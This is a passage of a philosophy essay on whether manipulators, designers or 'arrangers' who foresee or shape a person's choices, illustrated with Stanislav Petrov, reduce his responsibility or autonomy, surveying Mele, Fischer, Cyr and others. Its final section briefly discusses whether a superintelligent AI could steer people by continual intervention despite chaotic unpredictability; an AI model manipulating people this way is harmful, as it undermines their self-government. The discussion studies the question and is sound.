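| Herdova: being a tool | Full credit | Slightly reduced | Reduced further as his options narrow | Little or none |
| Deery and Nahmias: causal source | Full credit | Full credit, unless it foresees nearly everything | None, if stability takes priority | Full credit, unless it foresees nearly everything or stays on watch |
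| Schlosser: arranged circumstances | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit, if the situations only bring out his character | None, if it arranged everything that formed him |

Buckareff has no row because he asks whether a person acts at all, and Petrov does so in every column.

The agreement about the bare foreseer supports Armstrong, who thought that merely knowing what a meal will do isn't manipulation. But that agreement is to be expected, since most of these views object to someone's intending or steering the act, and a bare foreseer does neither.

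Yaffe's entry for the standing arranger is doubtful because his condition concerns how a person responds to reasons. The standing arranger keeps changing which reasons Petrov has, but not how he responds to them. The lifelong arranger is much more like Yaffe's captor, especially if it replaces a teacher whenever the boy begins to trust alarms.

Only Waller's view clearly implies that a one-off arranger reduces Petrov's responsibility. She would have to say the same about a fellow officer who openly persuaded Petrov to keep quiet, so the reduction can't be large. Her condition also requires another agent with an intention. If a machine selected whatever seating had produced the fewest reports in the past, without intending anything, it would fall outside her view and those of Barnes and Herdova. Yaffe would not treat the lack of an intention as decisive, as his robotic tutor example shows.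 Deery and Nahmias don't explicitly mention the content of anyone's intention either, although a machine that would not adjust its choices to get Petrov's silence would be a weak rival to him as the source of that silence.

The lifelong arranger also brings back the problem of Extra Killing, this time without surgery. Suppose it raised Petrov to distrust alarms only so that he would ignore the satellite warning one night in 1983. Years later he ignores a fire alarm in his block of flats, and a neighbour whom he could have woken dies. The arranger never thought about fires. On Waller's condition, Petrov deserves less praise for ignoring the satellite warning and full blame for ignoring the fire alarm, although the same trait, from the same schooling, led to both. Anyone who rejects this pair of verdicts has to look at how he acquired the trait, regardless of what the arranger intended.

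## Do history-based accounts of autonomy condemn the arranger?

Mele compares Sally with Chuck, the man whose values the psychologists copied into her, to show why it might matter how a person acquired a trait. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly. He freely set out to become wholehearted about this and about mercilessly bullying vulnerable people, and he succeeded. One day he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don.

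Chuck made himself a killer, while other people made Sally one as she slept. When Chuck and Sally kill, they have similar values and may be equally good at responding to reasons, yet many people blame Chuck and excuse Sally. If those people are right, an account that looks only at a person's state at the time of the act must be missing something.

Writers on autonomy have long tried to draw a similar line. Everyone's choices are influenced by something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes the problem as distinguishing influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine it but disagree about why. According to history-based accounts, the answer lies in how a person came to have the values she acts on.

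### Four conditions on a person's past

When Mele first gave his account in 1995, it was about which values are a person's own. Roughly, a value is not Sally's own if she got it through bypassing, is practically unable to shed it, and did not arrange the bypassing herself. Bypassing changes someone's attitudes without engaging her capacities to assess, endorse, sustain or modify them.

It does not follow that nobody is responsible for acting on such a value. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, stresses that someone who can't get rid of a value may still be able to refrain from acting on it. When Mele later extended his account to responsibility, he therefore asked for more. On the later version, a person is not directly responsible for an act (responsible for the act itself, not because of something he did earlier) if all of the following are true:

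1. For years, his values ruled out his even wanting to do such a thing.
2. He was responsible for having values like that.
3. Very recent bypassing, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values, so that the act now attracts him.
4. Because of the transformation, either he can hold back only by drawing on newly implanted values that are radically unlike the ones he lost, or he can't bring himself to hold back at all.

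The inability in the last clause is the kind Luther claimed when he broke with Rome. Daniel Dennett attributes it to seeing too clearly what the situation calls for and having self-control that works properly.

Sally meets all four clauses, assuming that she was responsible for her kindness. Chuck doesn't meet the third, because nobody bypassed him. Because of the fourth clause, Mele's condition would not excuse Sally if the psychologists had overlooked her old fondness for George's dog and that fondness could have stopped her.

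This is a *negative* condition, because a person meets it as long as certain things have not happened to him. Fischer and Ravizza's condition is *positive*. They hold that the process behind an act must be the agent's own, and that he makes it his own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, he must come to see himself as an agent whose choices affect the world, and as a fair target for praise and blame when he acts from that process. He must hold these views because of his evidence, not because somebody implanted them. Most people take responsibility in this way gradually in childhood, as adults thank them and tell them off. Sally took responsibility for her ordinary way of making up her mind, but never for a process that starts with psychologists rewriting her values overnight.

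Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers add authenticity to the usual requirements of control and knowledge for responsibility. They pay special attention to upbringing, because small children can't assess the values their parents teach them, but teaching a child to be honest does not wrong him. On their forward-looking account, a child's first values are authentic if instilling them in that way doesn't prevent him from becoming an adult who is responsible for acting on them. Teaching honesty by example meets this condition, but terrorising a child until he can never question a command does not. Because this makes authenticity depend on responsibility, Haji and Cuypers need some independent idea of what destroys responsibility, and the loss of the capacity to question is a plausible start.

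John Christman's condition concerns autonomy. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, distinguishes the autonomy that interests political philosophers from Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. On Christman's account, a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting, without distortion, on how she came to have it. Chuck would be satisfied with his history if he reflected on it.

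Sally's case is harder for Christman than it looks. If she read the psychologists' notes, she would judge them by Chuck's values, and she might be grateful to the psychologists. She would have been horrified before the manipulation, but she no longer has the values she had then. Christman can reply that reflection doesn't count if the manipulation has also shaped the standards behind it. He then needs a way to tell distorted reflection from ordinary reflection, even though upbringing shapes everybody's standards.

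### Positive or negative?

Fischer (2021), in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, reviews Mele's 2019 book on manipulated agents. He agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on history, and argues that the historical condition should be positive.

The two kinds of condition give different results for a person with no history, whom philosophers call an *instant agent*. Suppose a freak event assembles a fully competent adult out of nothing, and a minute later he finds a wallet and keeps it. He meets Mele's condition because nobody has erased his values, but he fails Fischer and Ravizza's because he has not taken responsibility for anything. He will fail it at least until he has learned how people respond to what he does.

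They also diverge over people with unusual opinions. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza 2000) discusses Mele's example of Phil, who has thought carefully about determinism and concluded that nobody is morally responsible, though he regards responsibility as a very useful myth. If being responsible requires Phil to see himself as a fair target for blame, his view seems to excuse everything he does, and few people would accept that excuse from someone who had wronged them.

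Still, there is some reason to accept a positive condition. Suppose a boy's family teaches him that a spirit moves his limbs and chooses his words. Nobody has bypassed any capacity he already had, and he has lost no earlier values. Yet he has never learned to think of his acts as his own doing, and blaming him seems inappropriate. Mele could excuse him on other grounds, for instance that he doesn't understand what he is doing, so the case isn't decisive.

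The choice makes less difference for arrangers than one might expect. An arranger could make Petrov fail the positive condition by raising him to see himself as a component that passes reports upwards and is never answerable for them. But a man raised that way would have passed the warning on, so an arranger who wanted an officer to disobey would have good reason to raise one who felt answerable for what he did.

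### Whether history matters at all

Frankfurt denies that Sally's past excuses her. In a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he writes that how freely a person acts does "not depend on the origin of the conditions" that lead him to choose. On this view, known as *internalism*, only what is going on in a person's head around the time of the act matters, so Sally is as responsible as Chuck.

In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr retells a gentler story of Mele's. Beth is a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor thinks she should do nothing but work, and after failing to persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about her studies. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the two and stays behind, which offends her friends. The professor has clearly wronged her, but it is less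 obvious that her friends would be wrong to be annoyed with her.

Cyr has argued that compatibilists should be internalists because of constitutive luck, which is luck in the character one has. Anyone who is ever responsible must have a first act for which they are responsible, and that act comes from a character they had no part in making. Compatibilists allow that a child can be responsible for such an act. Cyr sees no relevant difference between the child and an adult whom manipulators have given a new character, because both have their characters by luck.

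A defender of Mele can reply that the child, unlike Sally, did not lose anything. Sally had a character of her own, one she was responsible for, and the psychologists destroyed it. Clauses 1 and 2 of Mele's condition are meant to mark this loss. The underlying disagreement is whether the loss should excuse Sally or only make us pity her.

Internalists can soften their verdict on Sally. Cyr thinks compatibilists should say that some adults whom manipulators have altered are responsible, but to a lesser degree. McKenna once suggested that such people are just as responsible for their acts as anyone else, but responsible for fewer things. On this view, Chuck is responsible for killing Don and for being the sort of man who would kill him, while Sally is responsible only for killing George. This explains quite well why we recoil from Chuck more than Sally, but it doesn't remove the feeling that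 Sally shouldn't be held responsible for George's death either.

Petrov's case is about praise, and De Marco and Cyr report a version of the pair that is also about praise. Manipulators turn Chuck into someone as sweet as Sally, and he spends the next day on charitable deeds that he could not have considered before. Some philosophers hold that responsibility is, roughly, the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. They can excuse Sally, who has lost that ability, and still praise the new Chuck, who has gained it. Many other people would give him no credit. Anyone who would credit Chuck has no reason to withhold credit from Petrov, who had good reasons and whose character was not rewritten under most of the arrangers' plans.

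### A storm instead of psychologists

If Sally's history excuses her, it shouldn't matter whether anybody was behind it. De Marco and Cyr test this with a natural-force case, in which an accident replaces the manipulators. Natalie was just as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm passed over her house one night. She woke with much the same new values as Sally, thought things over in much the same way, and killed her neighbour. Bypassing explains equally well why Natalie and Sally aren't responsible. And nobody can be excusing Natalie out of anger at her manipulators, because she had none.

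Xiaofei Liu denies that cases involving natural forces count against the view that the manipulator is what matters. In his version, *Machine Induction*, Professor Plum grows up among radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed the machine or controls it. The signals act on his senses and help to cause his character, values and thoughts on particular occasions, but he thinks like an ordinary person and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Eventually, under their influence, he kills White. Liu sees no relevant difference between this Plum and anyone else in a deterministic world, so he concludes that a compatibilist should hold Plum responsible.

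He then poses a dilemma for defenders of bypassing. If they excuse Plum because the signals bypassed him, they must also excuse ordinary determined people, and so give up compatibilism. If they hold Plum responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the same signals, which is a hard-line reply.

De Marco replies that Liu conflates two versions of the story. In the strong version, Plum could not even have wanted to kill White until the signals suddenly transformed him. This makes him like Natalie and unlike ordinary determined people, who can usually assess their values and seldom undergo such a transformation. Excusing him therefore doesn't threaten compatibilism. In the weak version, the signals affect Plum as a friend's provoking words might, and he is responsible. He is still responsible if a manipulator sends the signals, but few people would find that surprising,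 so accepting it doesn't really count as taking a hard line.

De Marco seems right that each horn of the dilemma depends on a different description of the signals. He concedes that many versions fall between the two, with changes too large to ignore but too small to amount to a new character. He suggests that responsibility in these versions comes in degrees and falls as the change gets bigger. This is plausible, although it leaves us without a sharp test.

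Liu compares the weak signals to "situational cues", a fair description of what an arranger supplies. If De Marco is right, the engineer in the canteen affects Petrov the way a friend's remark would, and it doesn't matter whether a plan, a machine or a shortage of chairs put the engineer there.

### Is a breakfast a case of bypassing?

The engineer gives Petrov something to think about, but the porridge is not a reason to keep quiet about five missiles. If it affects his decision through blood sugar, it bypasses his judgement.

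But such influences are common in everyday life. De Marco cites McKenna's list, which includes a lapse of attention from bad digestion, a spike in blood sugar, and an unexpected remark about one's abusive father. McKenna finds it hard to see why these should impair someone's control when everything else is working normally. If bypassing by itself removed responsibility, people would rarely be responsible for what they do. This is why Mele's condition includes a sudden and radical change of values. The porridge leaves Petrov with the values he had when he woke, and those values never ruled out keeping quiet. He doesn't meet the first, third or fourth clause.

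The remark about the father shows that words can influence a person in the way food can. Suppose a colleague mentions Petrov's father in passing, and the memory of a man who shouted orders makes Petrov less inclined to obey his own orders. He understands the remark, but it has no bearing on whether the missiles are real. An arranger could therefore steer him through conversation without giving him a reason. The test is whether he could weigh the influence, and he may be as unable to weigh the influence of a remark as that of a meal.

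An influence that bypasses Petrov's judgement at breakfast may still leave him able to revise the resulting attitude at midnight. If he notices that he feels unusually calm, he can ask himself whether the evidence justifies the calm, look at the screen again, and either stand by his decision or change it.

An influence can also bypass someone's judgement and improve it. If Petrov had skipped breakfast, he might have panicked, and a bowl of porridge might have helped him notice that nobody would start a war with five missiles. His decision would then have depended on the porridge because it let him reason properly. This kind of influence is compatible with history-based conditions on responsibility.

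A cook who planned all this might still have manipulated Petrov. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the dominant view as holding that one person manipulates another only if he intentionally bypasses or subverts the other's rational capacities. If that is right, an arranger who serves porridge to alter Petrov's mood manipulates him, and one who seats him next to a truthful engineer does not. Gorin questions this view, and the engineer case is a reason to question it, since the arranger uses Petrov just as much there. It doesn't follow in either case that Petrov loses credit, because whether the arranger manipulated him may be a separate question from how freely he decided.

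Philosophers also dispute whether nudges bypass people's capacities at all, as De Marco mentions. De Marco adds that the evidence that nudges work is contested, although at least one study that survives the recent criticisms finds that some do. A human who tried to steer Petrov through his breakfast would probably fail, but the problem would be much more pressing if an arranger could do it reliably.

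Fischer and Ravizza's condition has a similar result in the porridge case. Anyone who takes responsibility for his own deliberation also takes responsibility for how hunger and tiredness affect it. Christman's condition applies to values, and Petrov's values haven't changed. He might be appalled to learn why he kept quiet and still not want to disown his caution.

### Many small situations

Mele's condition concerns sudden and radical changes, so a patient arranger might seem able to avoid it by altering a person a little at a time until he had whatever character the arranger wanted.

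De Marco considers this possibility in *A Lifetime of Weak Manipulation*. Throughout Plum's life, a manipulator sends him signals of the mild kind. None gives him a value he can't shed or reverses his character, and he has control whenever he acts on one. After a long series of them, he gets a last slight push, decides to kill White, and does. De Marco isn't sure how people will react to this story. One can accurately describe what led to the murder as a series of nudges or as a series of choices, all within Plum's control. He observes that advertisers and political campaigns already do something similar when they direct many small influences at us to produce one purchase or one vote.

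This is reassuring about each choice, but a series of choices can have features that no single choice has. Carl, for example, gives in to about one in twenty of his daily urges to snack. If the chance is the same every day and the days are independent, the probability that he resists for sixty days in a row is less than five per cent. The manipulator can be almost certain that Carl will snack within two months, although it can't be at all confident that he will snack on any particular day.

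The standing arranger uses the same method when it sends in one colleague after another. Petrov could resist any of them, and he is responsible for listening to the one who persuades him, but he has little control over whether *somebody* will persuade him before the night ends. History-based accounts don't apply here, because they concern how a person came to be the way he is, and the standing arranger doesn't change Petrov's values.

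A lifelong arranger does change the person. De Marco gives two reasons why mild influences might add up to something worse. They might come so quickly that they amount to one large change, or the person might have no opportunity along the way to shed his new attitudes, learn to resist them, or work them into the rest of his values. De Marco also holds that even someone who has changed as radically as Sally can become responsible for acting on her new values once she has had such opportunities. Time helps only because it usually brings these opportunities.

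That suggests it is better to ask whether someone with a slowly arranged character had a chance to reconsider than to ask how big each step was. Suppose Petrov's distrust of alarms grew over thirty years in which he also met people who trusted alarms, saw an alarm save lives, and had to decide what he thought. Then his distrust is as much his own as most people's convictions are, even if an arranger picked the teachers who first suggested it. But suppose the arranger moved every colleague who trusted alarms to another base, and arranged for each real fire to happen when Petrov was on leave. The steps would be just as small, and nobody would have touched his brain, but he would never have had a chance to reconsider.

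Mele's condition does not clearly cover this second Petrov. Nothing about his change was sudden, and he used his capacities to assess whatever he came across. One could stretch "bypassing" to include keeping things out of someone's reach, since a capacity to revise one's views does little good if nothing prompts one to use it. Mele could then say that these values are not Petrov's own in his 1995 sense, but Mele's clauses about responsibility would still not apply. Haji and Cuypers can deal with the case more easily, at least for Petrov's early years, because they ask what an upbringing does to the adult's responsibility. If Petrov's upbringing left him unable to take a true alarm seriously, they would object to it.

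### Why Ernie passes, and whether the lifelong arranger must

Ernie passes nearly all of these tests. He had no earlier values for Diana to overturn, so Mele's clauses don't apply to him. He grew up like anyone else, learned that people would hold him to account, and came to agree that they should, which is what Fischer and Ravizza require. His parents did nothing that Haji and Cuypers would object to.

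Christman's condition leaves some doubt about whether Ernie is autonomous. If he learned about Diana, he might not mind, or he might feel that his whole character was designed for someone else's purposes. If he then disowned his values, he would not be autonomous. Oddly, two Ernies with identical zygotes could then differ in autonomy because one takes the news badly.

Defenders of history-based accounts mostly accept that Ernie may well be responsible. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, Mele allows that Ernie and Sally may differ in this way, and Fischer thinks they do. In his review of Mele, Fischer also offers an *error theory*, an explanation of why the argument from Ernie appeals to people even though it is mistaken. Cyr describes an intermediate position, on which tampering with an adult reduces her responsibility but designing someone from the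 start does not.

History-based accounts allow some of what a lifelong arranger does, because it too shapes someone from early on. These accounts concern what happened to a person, whatever the reason for it. If a boy would have been responsible had he come across his teachers, books and first commanding officer by chance, he is still responsible when an arranger has chosen them. Anyone who says that Ernie is responsible has no objection to an arranger that only makes choices like these.

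But Diana finished her work before the person she was creating existed. The lifelong arranger continues for decades, while a child develops his own values and the capacity to assess them. It can therefore bypass, erase or isolate them, and on some nights it may do what the psychologists did. It could also transform him by ordinary means. If it understood him well enough, it might stage a conversion of the kind Arpaly describes, perhaps by making sure that he was present at a particular death.

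If Petrov's respect for orders collapsed overnight after such an event, Mele would ask whether Petrov could freely have accepted or rejected the change. If he couldn't, and he met Mele's other conditions, he would not be responsible for what he did the next day. The verdict would be the same if he had come to the deathbed by accident. So such an account can excuse a Petrov raised by a lifelong arranger, but it must then also excuse a Petrov whose circumstances were the same by chance.

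History-based accounts also imply that an arranger's readiness to act does not matter. If it would have replaced a teacher who made the boy trust alarms, but never had to, the boy's history is the same as if nobody had been watching. On Yaffe's view of the captor who tracks his captive, by contrast, that readiness is what matters most.

### The four arrangers again

The table gives verdicts on Petrov's decision to keep quiet, assuming as before that the engineer and the colleagues tell him the truth. Every row is about credit except Christman's, which is about autonomy.

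| View | Bare foreseer | One-off arranger | Standing arranger | Lifelong arranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mele: no sudden transformation by bypassing | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit, unless it suddenly overturned values he was responsible for |
| Fischer and Ravizza: taking responsibility | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit, as long as he reasons in his usual way | Full credit, if he grew up to see himself as answerable |
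| Haji and Cuypers: authentic upbringing | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit, unless it raised him to be unable to question what he learned |
| Christman: no alienation from one's values | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless he would disown his distrust of alarms on learning its history |
| Frankfurt: history is irrelevant | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit, if he endorses his desire to keep quiet |

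The first three columns are almost uniform because none of those arrangers gives Petrov new values. This reflects a limit of the accounts as much as a fact about the arrangers, since the accounts were developed with people like Sally in mind. Anyone who thinks the standing arranger takes something from Petrov would need to look beyond how he acquired his character to explain what it takes.

History-based accounts do better than Waller's view on the case of the fire alarm that Petrov ignored years later. He acted on the same trait, with the same history, when he ignored the satellite warning and when he ignored the alarm. If the way he acquired that trait reduces his credit for ignoring the warning, it also reduces his blame for the neighbour's death, even though the arranger never considered fires.

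### Losing autonomy and keeping responsibility

Many people will still feel that a lifelong arranger has taken something from Petrov, even if every teacher it chose was a good one. Fischer suggests what this might be in his chapter in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), where he argues that moral responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. Someone can be responsible for what he does without "being guided internally", or listening to his own voice. Fischer admits that these metaphors are hard to make precise.

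Fischer arrives at the distinction through Frankfurt, whose condition on acting freely closely resembles Gerald Dworkin's condition on autonomy. An old objection to both is that if acting on a desire isn't enough for freedom, it is unclear why a second desire in favour of the first should help, since one can also ask where that desire came from. Fischer compares this to saying that the earth rests on a tortoise, which rests on another tortoise. Some philosophers try to stop the regress by requiring that a person act on what he judges to be worthwhile. Fischer replies that weak-willed people freely do things they judge to be bad, so responsibility can't require this. A smoker who lights up against her better judgement is to blame for breaking her promise to stop. It is much more natural to deny that she is governing herself than to deny that she is responsible.

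Fischer later applied the distinction to manipulated people such as Ernie. He thinks they lose autonomy but can still be responsible. That would explain why people who are quite sure that something is wrong in Ernie's case are much less sure that he should escape blame.

The proposal raises a problem for Fischer's own theory. If unease about Ernie concerns his autonomy, unease about Sally might too, and then nobody needs a historical condition on responsibility to excuse her. Frankfurt could accept that explanation of both cases. Fischer has to treat them differently, as he does with Pereboom's first two cases. He can say that Ernie's decision-making process is his own and Sally's is not. But that reply relies on the positive condition and gives no new support for it.

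It is also hard to say what "his own voice" could mean for Petrov. It can't mean a voice that nobody else trained, because parents and teachers train everyone's. It can't mean good reasoning either, because Petrov reasons as well as anyone. The most obvious remaining possibility is that he lacks his own voice because his life follows somebody else's plan. The requirement that nobody else plan one's life ran into trouble as a condition on responsibility with Natalie, whom nobody planned, but it is more plausible as a condition on autonomy. Being governed by another person is one way of failing to govern oneself, and there can be others, such as being struck by a storm.

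If so, the arrangers differ more in how they affect Petrov's autonomy than in how they affect the credit he deserves. The bare foreseer doesn't affect his autonomy, since it has no plan for him. The one-off arranger chooses one lunch companion for him, and he decides everything else. The standing arranger leaves each choice to him but makes sure that only one outcome is likely by the end of the night, so for a few hours he has little control over what happens at his own desk. The lifelong arranger does this for thirty years. Petrov could deserve full praise for keeping quiet in all four cases and still have good reason to wish he had been in the first.

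## Does the argument need determinism or certain foresight?

Plum and Ernie live in deterministic worlds, and their designers never miscalculate. An arranger in the real world might have neither advantage, because nobody knows whether our world is deterministic and even an excellent predictor of people is sometimes wrong. If Plum and Ernie seem unfree only because nothing else could have happened, or only because their designers could not fail, their stories have little bearing on Petrov and his breakfast companion.

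### Paru and the twins

Determinism is easy to remove from a manipulation story. Kearns removed it from Ernie's story by giving Ernie a constant small chance of collapsing. If Plum and Sally had also had a small chance of falling unconscious just before deciding to kill, nothing would have determined the murders, but hardly anyone would blame them more as a result.

A libertarian might reply that passing out is not something a person chooses, so the killer still had no real alternative. De Marco and Cyr describe a case, adapted from one of Mele's, that partly answers this objection. Paru is as sweet as Sally was, although she dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators alter her much as the psychologists altered Sally. The next day, right up to her decision, the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker, or fall unconscious.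 She chooses to kill Peter and does so.

If Paru isn't responsible, determinism can't be the reason. That supports Mele's doubt about Pereboom's explanation of why we excuse Plum. It also means that libertarians, who think undetermined choices can be free, have to explain why hers wasn't. They could point out that both of her options were murders, but a similar story could include a good option.

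### King's dilemma

Matt King told such a story in 2013, as part of a dilemma for incompatibilists who use manipulation arguments. Cyr sets out the dilemma and replies to it in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*. An incompatibilist who says that a manipulated person is not responsible either gives a reason for this or doesn't.

Suppose a defender of the manipulation argument gives a reason why the manipulated person isn't responsible. If the reason doesn't also apply to ordinary determined people, the no-difference premise is false. If it does, it is probably that neither person is the ultimate source of what he does. King objects that only an incompatibilist would accept that responsibility requires being the ultimate source, so the defender can't use this requirement to argue for incompatibilism.

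If she instead gives no reason and relies on our reaction to the story, then, King argues, she must accept a parallel argument that relies on the same reaction. Its first premise is that a manipulated person whose choice was undetermined is not responsible, even though that person meets the libertarian's conditions. Its second premise is that this person doesn't differ relevantly from ordinary people in an indeterministic world. So if the original argument refutes compatibilism, this one refutes libertarianism too.

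King adapts an example from Kane in which a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees a mugging and is torn between hurrying on and calling for help. Kane thinks she can be responsible whichever she does. King supposes that Ann has this conflict because of who she is, and that neuroscientists implant the same conflict in Beth, who had never been very ambitious or very helpful. (They are not the Ann and Beth of earlier examples.) When Beth sees the mugging, either choice is open to her, but the neuroscientists implanted both of her conflicting motives.

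Neal Tognazzini replies that an incompatibilist can use the manipulation story to give people a reason to believe that responsibility requires being the ultimate source of one's acts. This seems fair, since a conclusion someone reaches by thinking about a story is not an assumption she started with. A compatibilist can still argue that something else explains the story better.

Cyr thinks the proponent of the manipulation argument doesn't have to give a reason. Pereboom, for example, believes that nobody is responsible in the relevant sense, so he can agree that the libertarian's conditions are not enough for responsibility. The parallel argument threatens only incompatibilists who think we are sometimes responsible.

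Cyr also doubts that King's Beth is a good example. The neuroscientists gave her two motives of roughly equal strength but had no influence over which she would act on, so they did not manipulate her into either action. She also fails to meet Kane's conditions. Kane requires ordinary control over both of the competing efforts, which he compares to the control Fischer and Ravizza describe. On their account, an agent has this control only if she has taken responsibility for the process behind her choice, and Beth has had no chance to do so.

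Cyr therefore writes a better case. Beth is now a philosophy professor who does no more work than she must, and her dean wants her to be as industrious as Ann. A team implants dispositions like Ann's in her and then watches, ready to incapacitate her if she ever acts as Ann would not have. She never does. She gradually comes to see herself as answerable for what she does because she has always thought that nobody chooses the dispositions they begin with, not because the team makes her see herself that way. One day she sees a mugging, quickly thinks about something else, and hurries off to her committee work.

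Cyr argues that this Beth meets Kane's conditions, although her manipulators got what they wanted. A libertarian could reply that she is responsible, since she has had time to make her new dispositions her own. Cyr observes that this amounts to a hard-line reply, and a libertarian who gives it has little ground to object when a compatibilist gives the same reply about Plum.

He still rejects the second premise of King's parallel argument. In both manipulation and ordinary determinism, factors beyond a person's control settle what they do, which is plainly worrying. Ordinary people in an indeterministic world also begin with values they did not choose, but those values need not make any particular act likely decades later, and people can revise them in the meantime. King's argument can therefore show only that a particular libertarian account, such as Kane's, is incomplete, not that nobody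 is responsible in an indeterministic world.

In a later paper, *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Cyr (2020) uses a single case to challenge every libertarian account. He concludes that if manipulation is a problem, it is a problem for everyone who thinks people are free and responsible, not just for compatibilists.

### An Ernie whose choices are open

Paru and both Beths were adults when somebody altered them. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed case in which the designer finishes their work before the person exists and the person could still have chosen otherwise. They think it is hard to write such a case in which the person meets the usual libertarian conditions and still does not seem responsible.

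A large part of the difficulty is that Diana has to predict thirty years of Ernie's life. Paru's manipulators had to predict only one day, so they could leave her a few options and still be fairly sure of a murder. Suppose Ernie's character will depend on ten inner struggles, each equally likely to go either way. The chance that all ten go as Diana hopes is one in 1,024. If they do, most people will think that Ernie made himself what he is and that Diana was lucky.

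Diana could improve her chances by giving Ernie a zygote that strongly inclined him one way in each struggle, or by arranging for him to collapse whenever he was about to go the wrong way. But the more she does this, the easier it is for a libertarian to say that Ernie never had the alternatives that freedom requires. She would avoid the problem if she simply knew how each undetermined choice would turn out, as some theologians think God does. She can't work out his choices from the laws of nature and the present state of the universe, because in an indeterministic world these don't settle what he will choose.

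Libertarians therefore keep an advantage over compatibilists. Both have to explain what is wrong with altering an adult overnight, but Ernie's case seems to be mainly a problem for compatibilists, because it depends on determinism.

### What Diana could not know

The argument may need more than determinism. Diana is an intellect of the kind Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which knew every force and the position of everything in nature and so could calculate the whole future. Deery and Nahmias argue that in a universe with physical laws like ours, she could not exist even if determinism were true, although philosophers commonly assume that determinism would make such an intellect possible in principle.

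Their reason is that information can't travel faster than light. Suppose you set up 5,000 dominoes to fall in exactly 500 seconds, with the last one hitting a switch that lights a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. As you push the first domino, a flare leaves the sun. Its radiation reaches Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch, so the sign stays dark. However much you knew about the dominoes, you could not have known about the flare when you pushed the first domino.

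Diana faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. To be certain what Ernie will do in thirty years, she must know about everything that could affect him by then, including events happening now up to thirty light years away, which she cannot yet have learned about. Suppose an alien civilisation thirty light years away sends a message just as she makes the zygote. The message arrives shortly before the planned act, and Ernie stays at home to watch the news. Small disturbances can also have large effects in complicated systems such as brains and societies, so predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

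Deery and Nahmias conclude that manipulation arguments can't show that determinism by itself rules out freedom. At most, such arguments show that nobody is free in a deterministic world that allows perfect prediction, which ours doesn't. On their own test for the source of an act, a lifelong arranger threatened Petrov's credit only if it foresaw nearly everything or stayed on watch. If no agent in our universe can foresee enough over several decades, only an arranger that stays on watch is a threat.

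The obvious reply is that a manipulator doesn't have to be certain. Paru's manipulators could have failed, since she might have fallen unconscious, but she still seems unfree. De Marco and Cyr point out that anyone who agrees can make a manipulation argument without assuming perfect prediction. Deery and Nahmias answer that such stories still rely on too much foresight. The storyteller stipulates that only a few things can happen, but a manipulator who can't foresee distant events couldn't know or control how likely each of them was.

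That answer works much better for Diana than for Paru's manipulators, who need to look only one day ahead. A message that left a distant planet thirty years ago could still arrive tomorrow without warning, but far fewer surprises can arrive in one day than in thirty years. Deery and Nahmias allow that Diana might succeed with some predictions about the near future, because the Earth is relatively closed off from the rest of the universe. Someone can also be almost sure that nothing extraordinary will arrive from space before tomorrow without being able to see everything that might. So the limit that the speed of light puts on foresight hardly matters to an arranger that wants one decision from Petrov tonight.

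Another reply is that Diana might be lucky. She makes a zygote, hoping it will grow into a thief, and no factor she couldn't have known about interferes. Deery and Nahmias say that she is then only one of an enormous number of causes of the theft, and that people are much less likely to excuse the thief. Pereboom disagrees, and the dispute again depends on his case of a machine with no designer. For readers who excuse Plum when that machine alters him, the argument doesn't require Diana to predict anything.

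Todd took Diana's lack of nervousness as a sign that Ernie was not free to do otherwise. A Diana who can't see distant events has some reason to be nervous, but about solar flares and aliens, not about how Ernie will use his freedom if nothing unexpected happens. Todd could therefore still ask why Ernie himself gives her nothing to worry about.

Pereboom might also reply that his stories are meant to make the implications of determinism vivid, so they don't have to be physically possible. Deery and Nahmias think that a story can't do this if it includes a kind of control that determinism doesn't involve. They add that we learned what manipulation is from people who watch their victims and adjust, so our reactions to a Diana who never needs to adjust may be unreliable. This is a good reason for caution about Diana, but it doesn't remove the incompatibilist's basic worry that, in a deterministic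 world, events before Ernie's birth have settled what he will do, even if nobody can predict it.

Deery and Nahmias suggest that compatibilists could make unpredictability part of the difference between manipulated and ordinary people. Someone would then differ relevantly from Ernie if no agent in the universe could perfectly predict and control his decisions. This seems a weak point to rely on, because it would make Petrov's freedom depend partly on the speed of light, and Armstrong's doubt that a man's freedom depends on what others know about him applies here too.

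### Ten steps at ninety per cent

Chaos limits prediction much sooner than the speed of light does. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until the prediction is worthless. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson use the example of weather simulations, which do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically, although it isn't settled how much this affects the whole brain. Heninger and Johnson think that some human behaviour is probably unpredictable even for a superintelligence, and that this might make people harder to manipulate.

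Several readers answered that steering doesn't require long-range prediction. An expert pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she keeps it in regions of the table where her next shot will work. She has to keep playing, though, and one reader found this mildly reassuring, because if an AI had to keep intervening, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to escape its influence.

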